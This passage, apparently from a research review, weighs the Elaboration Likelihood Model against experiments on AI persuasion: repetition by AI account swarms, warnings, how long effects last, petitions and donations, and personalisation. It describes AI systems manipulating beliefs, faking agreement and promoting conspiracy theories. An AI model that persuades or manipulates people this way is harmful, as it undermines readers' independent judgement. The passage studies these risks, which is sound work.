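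Coordinated AI accounts could supply repetition and apparent agreement at the same time. If fifty accounts each post a claim once, in different words, readers see it as often as if one obvious enthusiast had posted it fifty times, but they may also conclude that fifty people believe it. Language models can easily produce the different wordings, and the variation makes it harder to spot that one operator runs all the accounts. However, the headline surveys repeated headlines word for word, so they do not show how well the effect of repetition survives rewording.

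Agreement can also mislead people who think carefully. In the Bayesian example, a message from an unreliable colleague had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raised a belief from 50% to about 55%. If ten people send such messages independently, the ratios multiply to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the belief should rise to 86%. If one person controls all ten accounts, the ten messages should raise the belief no more than a single message would. A reader who reasons perfectly but mistakes the accounts for independent people will end up at 86%. Fake agreement could therefore persuade through either route, and scrutinizing the arguments more closely might not protect readers.

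So far, researchers have mostly warned that AI could exploit repetition and apparent agreement. Gallegos and colleagues write that a small group could flood platforms with AI content and distort how much public support a policy appears to have. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites a 2025 paper on "malicious AI swarms" as a reason for concern about democratic norms. Neither team tested a swarm. An experiment could show people a claim once from one account, five times from one account, or once from each of five accounts. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of repetition, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of apparent agreement.

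### What can angry comments show?

*Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* (2025) reports that 90.5% of online comments on AI-generated rumours showed peripheral processing. The study used 11,942 comments collected over three days in July 2024 from Chinese platforms, including the video sites Douyin and Bilibili. The rumours included a fake collapse of the Hanging Monastery, an ancient temple on a cliff face. Two coders classed a comment as central if it gave reasons or evidence, questioned the source or discussed wider issues. They classed it as peripheral if it expressed emotion, deferred to authorities or the majority, attacked someone, or simply agreed. Emotional comments alone made up 68% of the total.

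The study treats the dominance of emotional comments as a sign that realistic AI content discourages careful thought. But many of the comments coded as peripheral came from people who knew or suspected that the content was fake, so the rumour had evidently not persuaded them. One commenter demanded severe punishment because "otherwise fake news for traffic will be everywhere". Another said "AI is scary these days".

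An emotional comment also doesn't show how its author reached a conclusion, because people rarely explain their reasoning in comments. One of the rumours was a video of a fight between people and monkeys on Mount Emei, and some viewers recognised that the monkeys were an African species. One of these viewers might write only "Disgusting, arrest whoever made this." The comment would count as peripheral, although the writer had examined the evidence closely. Another viewer could write the same words after reading one angry reply.

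The coders applied the categories consistently, but they could not code thoughts that people did not write down. The study also did not measure belief before and after the rumour, or compare these rumours with ones made without AI. People who comment may be more emotional than those who only watch, a limitation stated in the study. The 90.5% figure describes what people post under a fake video, not how many people a rumour persuades or by which route.

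### Do warnings make people think harder?

A warning that someone is about to try to persuade you could work in at least three ways, each of which should produce different results. It could make you examine the arguments more carefully and even-handedly, make you want to argue back, or act as a cue that gives you a reason to discount whatever comes next.

| How the warning works | Effect on strong arguments | Effect on weak arguments | Effect on people who won't make an effort |
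|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts even-handed scrutiny | As persuasive as before, or more | Less persuasive | Little |
| Prompts people to argue back | Less persuasive | Less persuasive | Little |
| Gives a reason to distrust the source | Less persuasive | Less persuasive | Possibly large, if they notice the warning |

If warnings work by raising scrutiny, they should help least with a low-involvement audience, because telling people to read a message carefully cannot make them care about the issue.

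Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that language models can sound persuasive without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning was under 60 words long, and they tested it in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a model that usually argued against their existing view. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, discussed one of fifteen political questions, and some participants also learned which side the model would take.

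The general warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points in the first experiment (0.7 to 2.9) and by 3.2 points in the second (from a reduction of 6.5 to an increase of 0.04). Telling people which side the model would argue for had no clear additional effect. Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48% (37% to 59%). The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

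The 48% figure is less certain than its confidence interval implies. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, so that would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the issues differently, so they don't contradict each other, but "about half" depends on which one is used. The experiments also had no group that discussed something unrelated, so part of the 8.42 points may be ordinary drift in people's answers. The warning still had a real effect, because the researchers assigned it at random.

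The experiments do not show how the warnings worked, because Orchinik and Rand did not compare strong arguments with weak ones or report how hard people thought. They found no significant variation in the warnings' effect across 32 separate estimates, which included factual and emotional appeals. If the warnings had made people scrutinize messages more, they might have weakened emotional appeals more than factual ones, but with so many small comparisons, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference.

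DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide better evidence on the mechanism in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to correct the belief in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

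The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23% (9% to 35%). People who read the stronger warning also wrote more in the conversation and argued more, according to a language model that compared pairs of transcripts. There was little sign that they became dismissive or stopped trying.

Simple discounting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. The most likely explanation is that the warning led people to look for objections, which the Elaboration Likelihood Model calls biased elaboration. Even-handed scrutiny fits poorly, because if the economists' arguments were good, people who examined them fairly should have found them at least as convincing as before, but persuasion fell. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison did not check that the arguments were strong in the model's sense, so fair-minded readers may have found them weak.

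The authorship label used by Gallegos and colleagues presented AI as an expert, while both sets of warnings gave people a reason to suspect it. This may help explain why the label and the warnings had different effects.

Everyone in the warning experiments had agreed to take part, saw a warning and then had to write replies. Someone scrolling through a feed may not read 60 words of advice and doesn't have to reply. If warnings work because people argue back, their effect on that person could be close to zero. Researchers could test this by placing strong and weak AI-written posts in a simulated feed, adding a short warning to half of them, and letting participants skip whatever they like.

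## Do attitudes changed by AI last and lead to action?

The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that careful thought makes attitudes last longer and guide behaviour better. If so, researchers can get indirect evidence of which route an AI conversation used by measuring people's attitudes again a few months later. If the conversation worked mainly through cues, most of its effect should have faded by then.

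### How much of the effect remains?

In the first of their 2025 experiments on British policy issues, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The conversations had kept 36% of their immediate persuasive effect in one set and 42% in the other.

A US election experiment gave a similar figure. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, says that roughly a third of the effect persisted a month later, which would be about one point.

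The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, and 2,782 people, about two thirds of those who had discussed policy issues, rated their attitudes again. About ten months had passed for most of them, and at least five for the rest. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

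Taken together, these figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 40% of it survived each month, only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, would be left after ten months, but AI kept about 14%. One simple description is that part of the effect lasts and the rest shrinks by a fixed proportion every month. If s is the lasting share and d is the fraction of the rest that survives each month, the share remaining after t months is:

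s + (1 − s)dᵗ

With s = 0.14 and d = 0.30, this gives 40% after one month and 14% after ten. The match proves nothing, because two free numbers can fit any two results, and these results come from studies with different issues and AI models. An average of 14% could mean that everyone kept a seventh of their shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the others went back to their old view. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, we would expect something like the second pattern, with the people who had thought most about the arguments keeping most of the change. To check, researchers would need to measure thinking during the conversation and follow up with the same people several times.

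### Did AI's effect fade faster than the human persuaders'?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept 14% of its persuasive effect, while human persuaders kept 5%. They had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid replies might have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims than the humans' slower, briefer replies did.

Those two percentages are much less precise than they look. Dividing the confidence intervals at follow-up by the immediate effects gives a range of about 3% to 26% for AI and −15% to 26% for humans. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their immediate effect, their effect at follow-up would have been 1.0 point, well within their interval. The data therefore show no sign that AI's effect faded faster, but they can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up,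 although they used the same statistical models as before.

The comparison is also unfair because AI initially moved people much further than the humans did. It also gave them about 37 claims to remember instead of a handful, which could have made the change last even if people hadn't scrutinized the claims. A fairer test would send the same AI replies either at once or after a pause long enough for people to read the previous reply and object to it. If both versions moved people equally at first, but the change faded faster without the pauses, that would support the Elaboration Likelihood Model.

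The follow-up is more useful for addressing a different concern, that participants change their answers carelessly or to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that neither carelessness nor a wish to please explains well why an effect would still be there months later.

### Why did changes in conspiracy beliefs last?

The best-known claim of durable AI persuasion comes from an older paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, over about eight minutes. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than among people who chatted with the AI about something else.

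Two months later, average belief had changed by only 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31), so probably no more than about a seventh of the effect had faded. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell, by about 3 points, and most of that drop remained after two months.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the study. According to Phelan, Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted in September 2026, covers 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and they still state in its revised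 abstract that the effect remained after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, though the exact figures given before this paragraph come from the original article.

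Costello and colleagues take the lasting change as a sign that people used the central route. This is plausible because participants had just written out their reasons and the AI responded to them, so it would have been hard to follow the conversation without comparing those reasons with the AI's answers.

But the topic could also explain the durability. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory will find that most newspapers and officials agree with their new view, while someone a chatbot has persuaded about immigration will soon hear the other side again. A conspiracy theory is also a claim about what happened, so a person who learns that a piece of evidence for it was wrong can simply remember that. Support for a policy depends on priorities, which may shift from week to week.

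Prior belief also matters here. The conspiracy believers already knew their subject and its supposed evidence, so they could connect the counterarguments to what they knew. In the British experiments, the researchers assigned people a policy issue that many of them may rarely have thought about. These participants were closer to a low-involvement audience, so the loss of about 60% of the effect in a month is a better guide to such an audience than the near-perfect persistence in the conspiracy study.

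### What can persistence reveal about the route?

An attitude based on a cue can outlast a carefully formed one, contrary to the model's prediction, if the person holding it sees fewer opposing messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each opposing message leaves a carefully formed attitude with 90% of its strength and a cue-based one with 70%. After ten opposing messages on a widely debated topic, the carefully formed attitude has 35% of its original strength (0.9¹⁰). After one opposing message on a topic that gets little debate, the cue-based attitude still has 70%. A researcher who saw only the follow-up results would wrongly conclude that the people with the cue-based attitude had thought more.

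Forgetting causes a similar problem, because a person can weigh an argument about bus regulation carefully and then never have a reason to think about the subject again.

Direct tests of resistance to opposing messages are rare, and it is hard to tell which route to persuasion explains the one clear result. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increases. An attitude based on cues might give way to a correction, but so would one that a careful person had based on false evidence, because it is reasonable to give up a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.

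*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation meant to make people reflect, without pushing a conclusion, made them more aware that their own views might be wrong, and that the effect was the same size 14 days later. The Elaboration Likelihood Model would predict this persistence for a method that encourages thought. But two weeks is a short time, and the confidence interval includes a loss of about half the effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports effects that lasted more than two weeks, but one of its two follow-up comparisons included only about 20 people and was not statistically significant.

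None of the follow-up studies on policy, candidates or conspiracy theories varied how much people could think about the same message, so none directly tested the Elaboration Likelihood Model's prediction. But they make it unlikely that AI conversations produce only momentary reactions to cues.

### Do people act on what AI tells them?

The Elaboration Likelihood Model's other prediction is about behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get 14,779 British adults to do something for a political cause. People in the treatment group talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as electoral reform, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. They counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address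 on a separate website. A control group discussed a neutral topic.

| Action | First experiment (September 2025) | Second experiment (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directing charity money to the organisation behind the petition | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks in a tedious fundraising task (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

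The effect on clicking is the weakest. It was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Instructions to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition more than other instructions (0.20 against 0.07 in the first experiment), but made no difference to signing. In the second experiment, the same strategy had the smallest effect on signing (16.2 points). The largest effect (23.7 points) came from letting the model choose freely among all the techniques, which included emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act.

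These correlations were calculated across a small number of conditions, not across individual people. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to link to attitudes. Attitude change and action may therefore still be moderately related.

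Even so, the result counts against inferring the central route from the success of facts. If information had changed attitudes through careful thought, the model would lead us to expect it to produce more action, but it did not. The most likely explanation is that the messages changed some people's attitudes and led other people to sign. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who had.

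An invented example shows how this removes the link. In a group of 100 people, 40 already support a petition. One chatbot gets 12 of these supporters to sign without changing anyone's opinion, so signing rises by 12 percentage points while average support stays the same. Another chatbot moves the other 60 people 10 points towards support, which raises the group's average by 6 points, but not far enough for any of them to sign. The supporters may have formed their attitudes years ago, by either route, so researchers can learn little from their signatures about how they processed the chatbot's message. To test the model, researchers would have to follow the newly persuaded people and see which of them act when they later get the chance.

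Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found that changes in belief did not always carry over into action. They asked people to write mock social media posts about the conspiracy theory they had discussed. Conversations against the theory had a large effect on the posts, but conversations in favour of it had little, even though they had changed what people believed.

### The donation experiment

In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people donated to charity. Participants talked either to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what individual donations achieve.

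Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, but most of the difference came from larger gifts.

About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision, and the AI's lead had fallen to 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0), at most about a third of its original size.

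Cue-based persuasion would produce this result, but so would several other things. People who gave generously the first time may have felt they had done their part. Others may have still believed the charity does good work but remembered its results less clearly when the second bonus arrived. The charity keeps the first donation either way, so a fundraiser who needs only a single decision has little need for a lasting attitude.

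The participants were also giving away money the researchers had just given them, in a study that already paid about £12 an hour. Nearly everyone in the experiments on persistence and action was paid to take part, and participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, this probably makes the results look more durable than they would be in an inattentive population, because people who have agreed to read and reply will think more about the arguments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found an immediate drop of 11 points in conspiracy belief in an additional sample from a survey supplier whose respondents are relatively inattentive, but those respondents still had to sit through the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI without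 being paid.

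## Does personalisation fit the model or break it?

People who are not paid to read a message can stop at any moment, and one way to hold their attention is to have a language model write each of them a different message. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected personalised persuasion at scale to be a "dramatic force multiplier". Their evidence that personal appeals work best was mostly customers' stated preferences. For example, 78% of customers said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise.

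Two papers from 2024 reported conflicting results on whether personalisation by AI works. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular psychological profiles, such as extraverts, and ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026), the personalised messages consistently beat generic ones in marketing, politics and health. People rated messages that matched their personality as more persuasive, and in some cases they were willing to pay more for the product.

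Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage. Their 8,587 participants gave demographic and political details, which a web application inserted into GPT-4's instructions so it could write for each person on the spot. The microtargeted messages moved attitudes by 4.83 points and messages written without the details by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226).

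### Four ways a match could persuade

Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a match between message and reader can play several roles, just as an expert source can. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes four.

A reader who is hardly thinking can use the match between a message and themselves as a cue, reasoning that "if it links to me or my values, it must be good." It may be enough for the writer to claim that the message fits the reader, even if it doesn't.

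Matching a message to an undecided reader can also make them think more about it, because people pay more attention to things that concern them. In a 1998 experiment by Petty and Wegener, people who cared a lot or a little about their public image read advertisements about either a product's image or its quality. The advertisements made either strong claims, such as lasting beauty, or weak ones, such as momentary beauty. The strength of the claims mattered more when the type of appeal matched the reader.

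When people are already thinking hard, a message matched to them can bias their thoughts. Image-conscious readers are more motivated to come up with favourable thoughts about an image appeal, so they may rate the same argument more highly than other readers would.

Finally, a match can make people more confident in thoughts they have already had. Santos and colleagues asked people to read a strong or weak message about a fictional company and then play a video game, the violent *Grand Theft Auto* or a non-violent one. Aggressive people relied more on their earlier thoughts about the company after the violent game, and unaggressive people did so after the non-violent one. The match between game and personality had nothing to do with the company, but it still increased the effect of people's thoughts on their opinion of the company, whether those thoughts were favourable or unfavourable.

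| What the match does | When it should happen | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a cue | Little thinking | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Increases thinking | Thinking neither low nor high to begin with | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Biases thoughts | Much thinking | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Raises confidence in thoughts | Much thinking, and the match comes after the message | More persuasive | Less persuasive |

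A matched message can backfire if its arguments are weak. Wheeler, Petty and Bizer (2005), in *Self-Schema Matching and Attitude Change*, found this pattern when they matched messages to people's extraversion and, separately, to their need for cognition. *A match made in the laboratory* reports experiments that primed participants instead of tailoring the message. Participants saw material that brought to mind a trait or stereotype, such as extraversion, and then read an advertisement that did or didn't match it. Argument quality mattered more when the advertisement matched, though only for some participants in the second experiment.

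Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, call matching one of the most reliable ways to strengthen an appeal, but also discuss cases in which it backfired. Petty co-wrote much of this work, including the review. The older experiments on involvement found much larger effects when he or his associates ran them than when other researchers did, so large replications by other groups would be more useful here than further studies of the same kind.

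None of the AI experiments on personalisation compared strong arguments with weak ones, so a small average effect could mean that tailoring hardly matters, or that it helps some messages and backfires with others.

### Better than what?

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison message. A matched message may do better than a mismatched one because the match helps or because the mismatch hurts. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated these effects by adding a neutral message.

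Researchers showed 1,101 Americans, spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, one of three advertisements for a fictional charity that worked to reduce crime. In the liberal version, the charity promised services such as education for people with criminal records. In the conservative version it promised neighbourhood watch groups, and in the neutral version it promised meetings with community leaders. Each version also described the charity's goals in political terms.

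Compared with the neutral advertisement, the conservative one lowered moderately liberal people's opinion of the charity by 1.05 standard deviations, while the liberal one raised it by only 0.07. Almost all the apparent benefit of matching therefore came from avoiding a mismatch.

The regression results show how much the choice of comparison matters across the whole sample. Let z be a person's political position in standard deviations from the average, with negative numbers for liberals. The predicted differences in attitude to the charity are:

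- Liberal advertisement minus neutral: −0.26 − 0.29z
- Conservative advertisement minus neutral: −0.50 + 0.49z

The liberal advertisement does better than the neutral one only when z is below about −0.90, and the conservative advertisement only when z is above about 1.02. On the original scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), the neutral advertisement is predicted to do best for everyone between about 2.4 and 5.7. If people are spread evenly across the scale, the averages are as follows.

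| Comparison | Average difference in attitude |
|---|---|
| Own side's advertisement against the other side's | +0.67 SD |
| Own side's advertisement against the neutral one | −0.04 SD |
| Best advertisement for each person against the neutral one for everyone | +0.06 SD |

The same data could therefore support a headline that matching has a large effect or no effect. The penalty for a mismatch is probably unusually high here, because the advertisements were openly partisan and the country is polarised. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect smaller penalties from subtler appeals, such as presenting a policy in terms of fairness or purity, because liberals and conservatives both hold these values to some extent.

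The penalty also makes guessing risky. Suppose a sender uses moderate liberals' data to guess their politics, so that those it classifies correctly get the liberal advertisement and those it misclassifies get the conservative one. With a gain of 0.07 and a loss of 1.05, it must be right more than 1.05 ÷ (1.05 + 0.07), or about 94%, of the time to do better than sending everyone the neutral version, and few campaigns can predict a stranger's politics that accurately.

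Even a correct guess about a trait may not be enough for matching to work. In *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits*, Briñol, Burton and colleagues review research in which matching worked better when people were confident they had the trait. A database may record someone's religion without recording whether they care about it.

Among the AI studies, an experiment by Simchon and colleagues compared matched messages with mismatched ones. According to Xu and colleagues, political advertisements written by ChatGPT were more persuasive when they suited the reader's openness. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with untailored ones, which is a harder test because a good general message may already suit most people.

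The comparison doesn't fully explain the conflict, since Matz and colleagues also reported gains over generic messages. Differences in what the studies measured may explain some of the rest. Many of the favourable results are ratings of how persuasive a message seems, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes to the issue. People can prefer a message written in their own style without agreeing with it any more than with another.

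The null result also doesn't rule out a small benefit from microtargeting, though it makes a large one unlikely. A standard calculation from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse for the microtargeted messages to about 0.8 points better.

### When AI tailors a message, the arguments change too

In Petty and Wegener's experiments, researchers wrote the arguments and controlled their strength. A language model told to write for a certain kind of person may change the arguments as well as the style.

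In their first study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write advertisements for flu vaccination and smartwatches, with separate versions of each for people high or low in openness and for people high or low in conscientiousness. They analysed answers from 189 Chinese adults who compared the high and low versions side by side. Only one of the four combinations of trait and topic showed a reliable matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them more than other people did, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations.

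The wording of the smartwatch messages may explain why the other combinations failed. The version for people low in openness listed functions such as health monitoring and mobile payments, while the version for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about its functions. Someone high in openness who wanted a useful watch had good reason to prefer the message meant for the other group.

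In a second study, Xu and colleagues told the model which core features to mention and let it vary only the style. Matching effects appeared for several traits and topics, which shows that a match in style can matter even when the core content stays the same. The study doesn't show which of the Elaboration Likelihood Model's four processes was responsible. The matched style could have acted as a cue or made readers more generous to the arguments.

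In the first study, participants as a whole preferred the vaccine message written for people low in openness, whatever their own personality. This preference, at 0.82 to 1.01 standard deviations, was larger than the one matching effect the study found. A sender who can test only a few messages may therefore gain more by finding a style that works for a vaccine than by tailoring the style to each reader.

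### Personal data or personal reasons?

Knowing someone's age and party is different from knowing why they hold an opinion. The AI studies have used both kinds of information, often under the same name.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) used the first kind in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 participants debated a set topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that participants would agree more with its side by 81.2% (26.0% to 160.7%), compared with a human opponent without it. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human opponent.

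The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so part of it may come from GPT-4's advantage as a debater, though the result is often taken to show that personal data makes AI persuasive. GPT-4's effect was reliable with the data and unreliable without it, but the two effects could still be close in size, so this contrast doesn't by itself show that the data made the difference. The wide interval also leaves the size of any benefit uncertain.

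Hackenburg and colleagues made the more direct comparison in their 2025 experiments on British policy issues, which tested the same kinds of chatbot with and without information about the participant. They personalised the chatbots in three ways. The first added the participant's initial attitude, and a written explanation of it, to the chatbot's instructions. The second trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with that information plus nine other details, including age, party, confidence in the attitude and how important the issue was to the person. The third used the same data to predict which of several possible replies would most persuade the participant.

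Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. Conversations moved attitudes by 9.4 points on average, so personalisation contributed about a twentieth of that. Most studies would miss a gain this small. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for people's initial views, a two-group experiment needs about 38,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. The gain is well within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts could not rule out, so the two null or near-null results are consistent.

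The finding fits poorly with a simple reading of the Elaboration Likelihood Model. Two of the methods used data on how important the issue was to each person, which is close to the model's concept of involvement. In principle, the chatbot could have given arguments to people who cared and cues to people who did not. If choosing the right route for each person made messages much more persuasive, the gain should have been larger.

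There are two good replies. First, nobody checked whether the systems used the data in this way. Second, a message with both strong arguments and plenty of cues, like Message C in the worked example, can work on both kinds of reader at once, and sorting readers then adds nothing.

The chatbots without personal data could still read a participant's objection and answer it during the conversation. The 0.43-point figure therefore measures the value of giving a chatbot information in advance, beyond what it learned by talking, and not the value of answering people's stated reasons.

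An experiment on election denial comes closer to answering that question but doesn't settle it. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026, *Dialogues on Democracy*) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. An AI fact-checked the claim each person had described, tailoring its response through information in one version and through values in the other. Both versions reduced people's confidence in their claim more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The two versions' effects did not differ significantly.

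Values-based tailoring seems to be of little use once an AI is answering the claim someone has made. But both versions of the AI answered that claim, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of answering it. That would have required a third AI that gave equally good evidence about election security in general. The plain statement can't serve as that comparison because it contained far less information.

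Argyle and colleagues found that a message microtargeted using demographic details did no better than a generic one, which is consistent with this pattern. Knowing what group someone belongs to gives an AI only a rough idea of what would change their mind, and a person who talks to it will often give it better information.

### Does a match make people think more?

In *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026) directly tested the model's account of relevance. They used ChatGPT and the video editor CapCut, with help from community members, to make four one-minute advertisements for an online nutrition and media literacy programme. Two were tailored to Somali American teenagers, and two resembled the health messages these teenagers usually see. Each of 230 Somali Americans aged 11 to 19 watched one advertisement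 and wrote down the thoughts they had while watching.

| Outcome | Effect of cultural tailoring | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance (1 to 5) | +0.23 | 0.30 |
| Liking for the advertisement (1 to 9) | +0.69 | 0.35 |
| Intention to use the programme (1 to 7) | +0.38 | 0.26 |
| Number of thoughts written down | +0.12 | 0.09 |

The effects on relevance and liking were statistically significant, and the effect on intention was borderline (p = 0.05). The effect on the number of thoughts was indistinguishable from zero. In a further analysis, tailoring increased intention more among teenagers who identified strongly as Somali. Simenec and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the Elaboration Likelihood Model among adolescents, and suggest that young people may need a different model.

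That conclusion is too strong. Participants wrote down an average of only 1.5 thoughts, which left little room to detect differences, and with 230 people the study could have missed an increase of up to about a third of a standard deviation. More importantly, the model predicts that when people use a match as a cue, it increases their liking and intentions without making them think more. The result counts against the idea that relevance always increases thought, but the model doesn't claim that it does.

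It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the cultural match. The scripts for the tailored advertisements offered evidence and used motivational language, while the typical ones used exaggerated claims and testimonials. Teenagers from any background might have preferred the tailored scripts. Showing all four advertisements to teenagers who are not Somali American would have helped to separate the effect of the cultural match from the effect of a better script.

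### A theory built on fixed messages

In the examination experiment, involved and uninvolved students heard the same arguments, so any difference in their reactions had to come from the students. Most tests of the Elaboration Likelihood Model likewise hold the message fixed and vary the audience, or change one thing about the message for everyone.

An AI that writes for each reader undoes this arrangement. Suppose it gives ten good reasons to people who care about a policy, gives everyone else two reasons and a list of famous supporters, and both groups move 6 points. An analyst comparing the groups would find that involvement made no difference, even though one group weighed arguments and the other followed a cue. Both processes work as the model describes, but the usual comparison can't detect them.

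Personalisation also makes argument quality harder to define. When every reader gets different arguments, there may be no suitable pilot group to sort strong arguments from weak ones. Researchers would then have to judge an argument by the reaction of the one person who read it, which would make O'Keefe's objection about circular definitions more serious.

The Elaboration Likelihood Model also treats the ability to think about a message as dependent on the reader and the circumstances. A language model lets the sender choose how difficult the message is for each reader. It can explain a tax reform in simple words to one reader and in technical terms to another, so that both can follow it, or it can make a weak case so difficult that readers give up checking it.

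In a conversation with a chatbot, the reader's thoughts can change the message as well as respond to it. A weak argument in a static message stays on the page, where a careful reader can notice it and be less persuaded. In a conversation, the chatbot can drop an argument when the reader objects and try another. The Elaboration Likelihood Model's prediction that extra scrutiny makes a weak message less persuasive may therefore hold for the first reply but fail by the fifth, because the reader's objections have led the chatbot to improve the message.

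### What would count against the model?

A defender can answer that none of this affects the theory itself. Petty and Cacioppo never said that a message means the same thing to everyone, as their cigarette advertisement shows. A chatbot changes which arguments and cues a person meets and how difficult the text is, but the person still gives some amount of thought to the words on the screen at each moment and processes them in the same ways.

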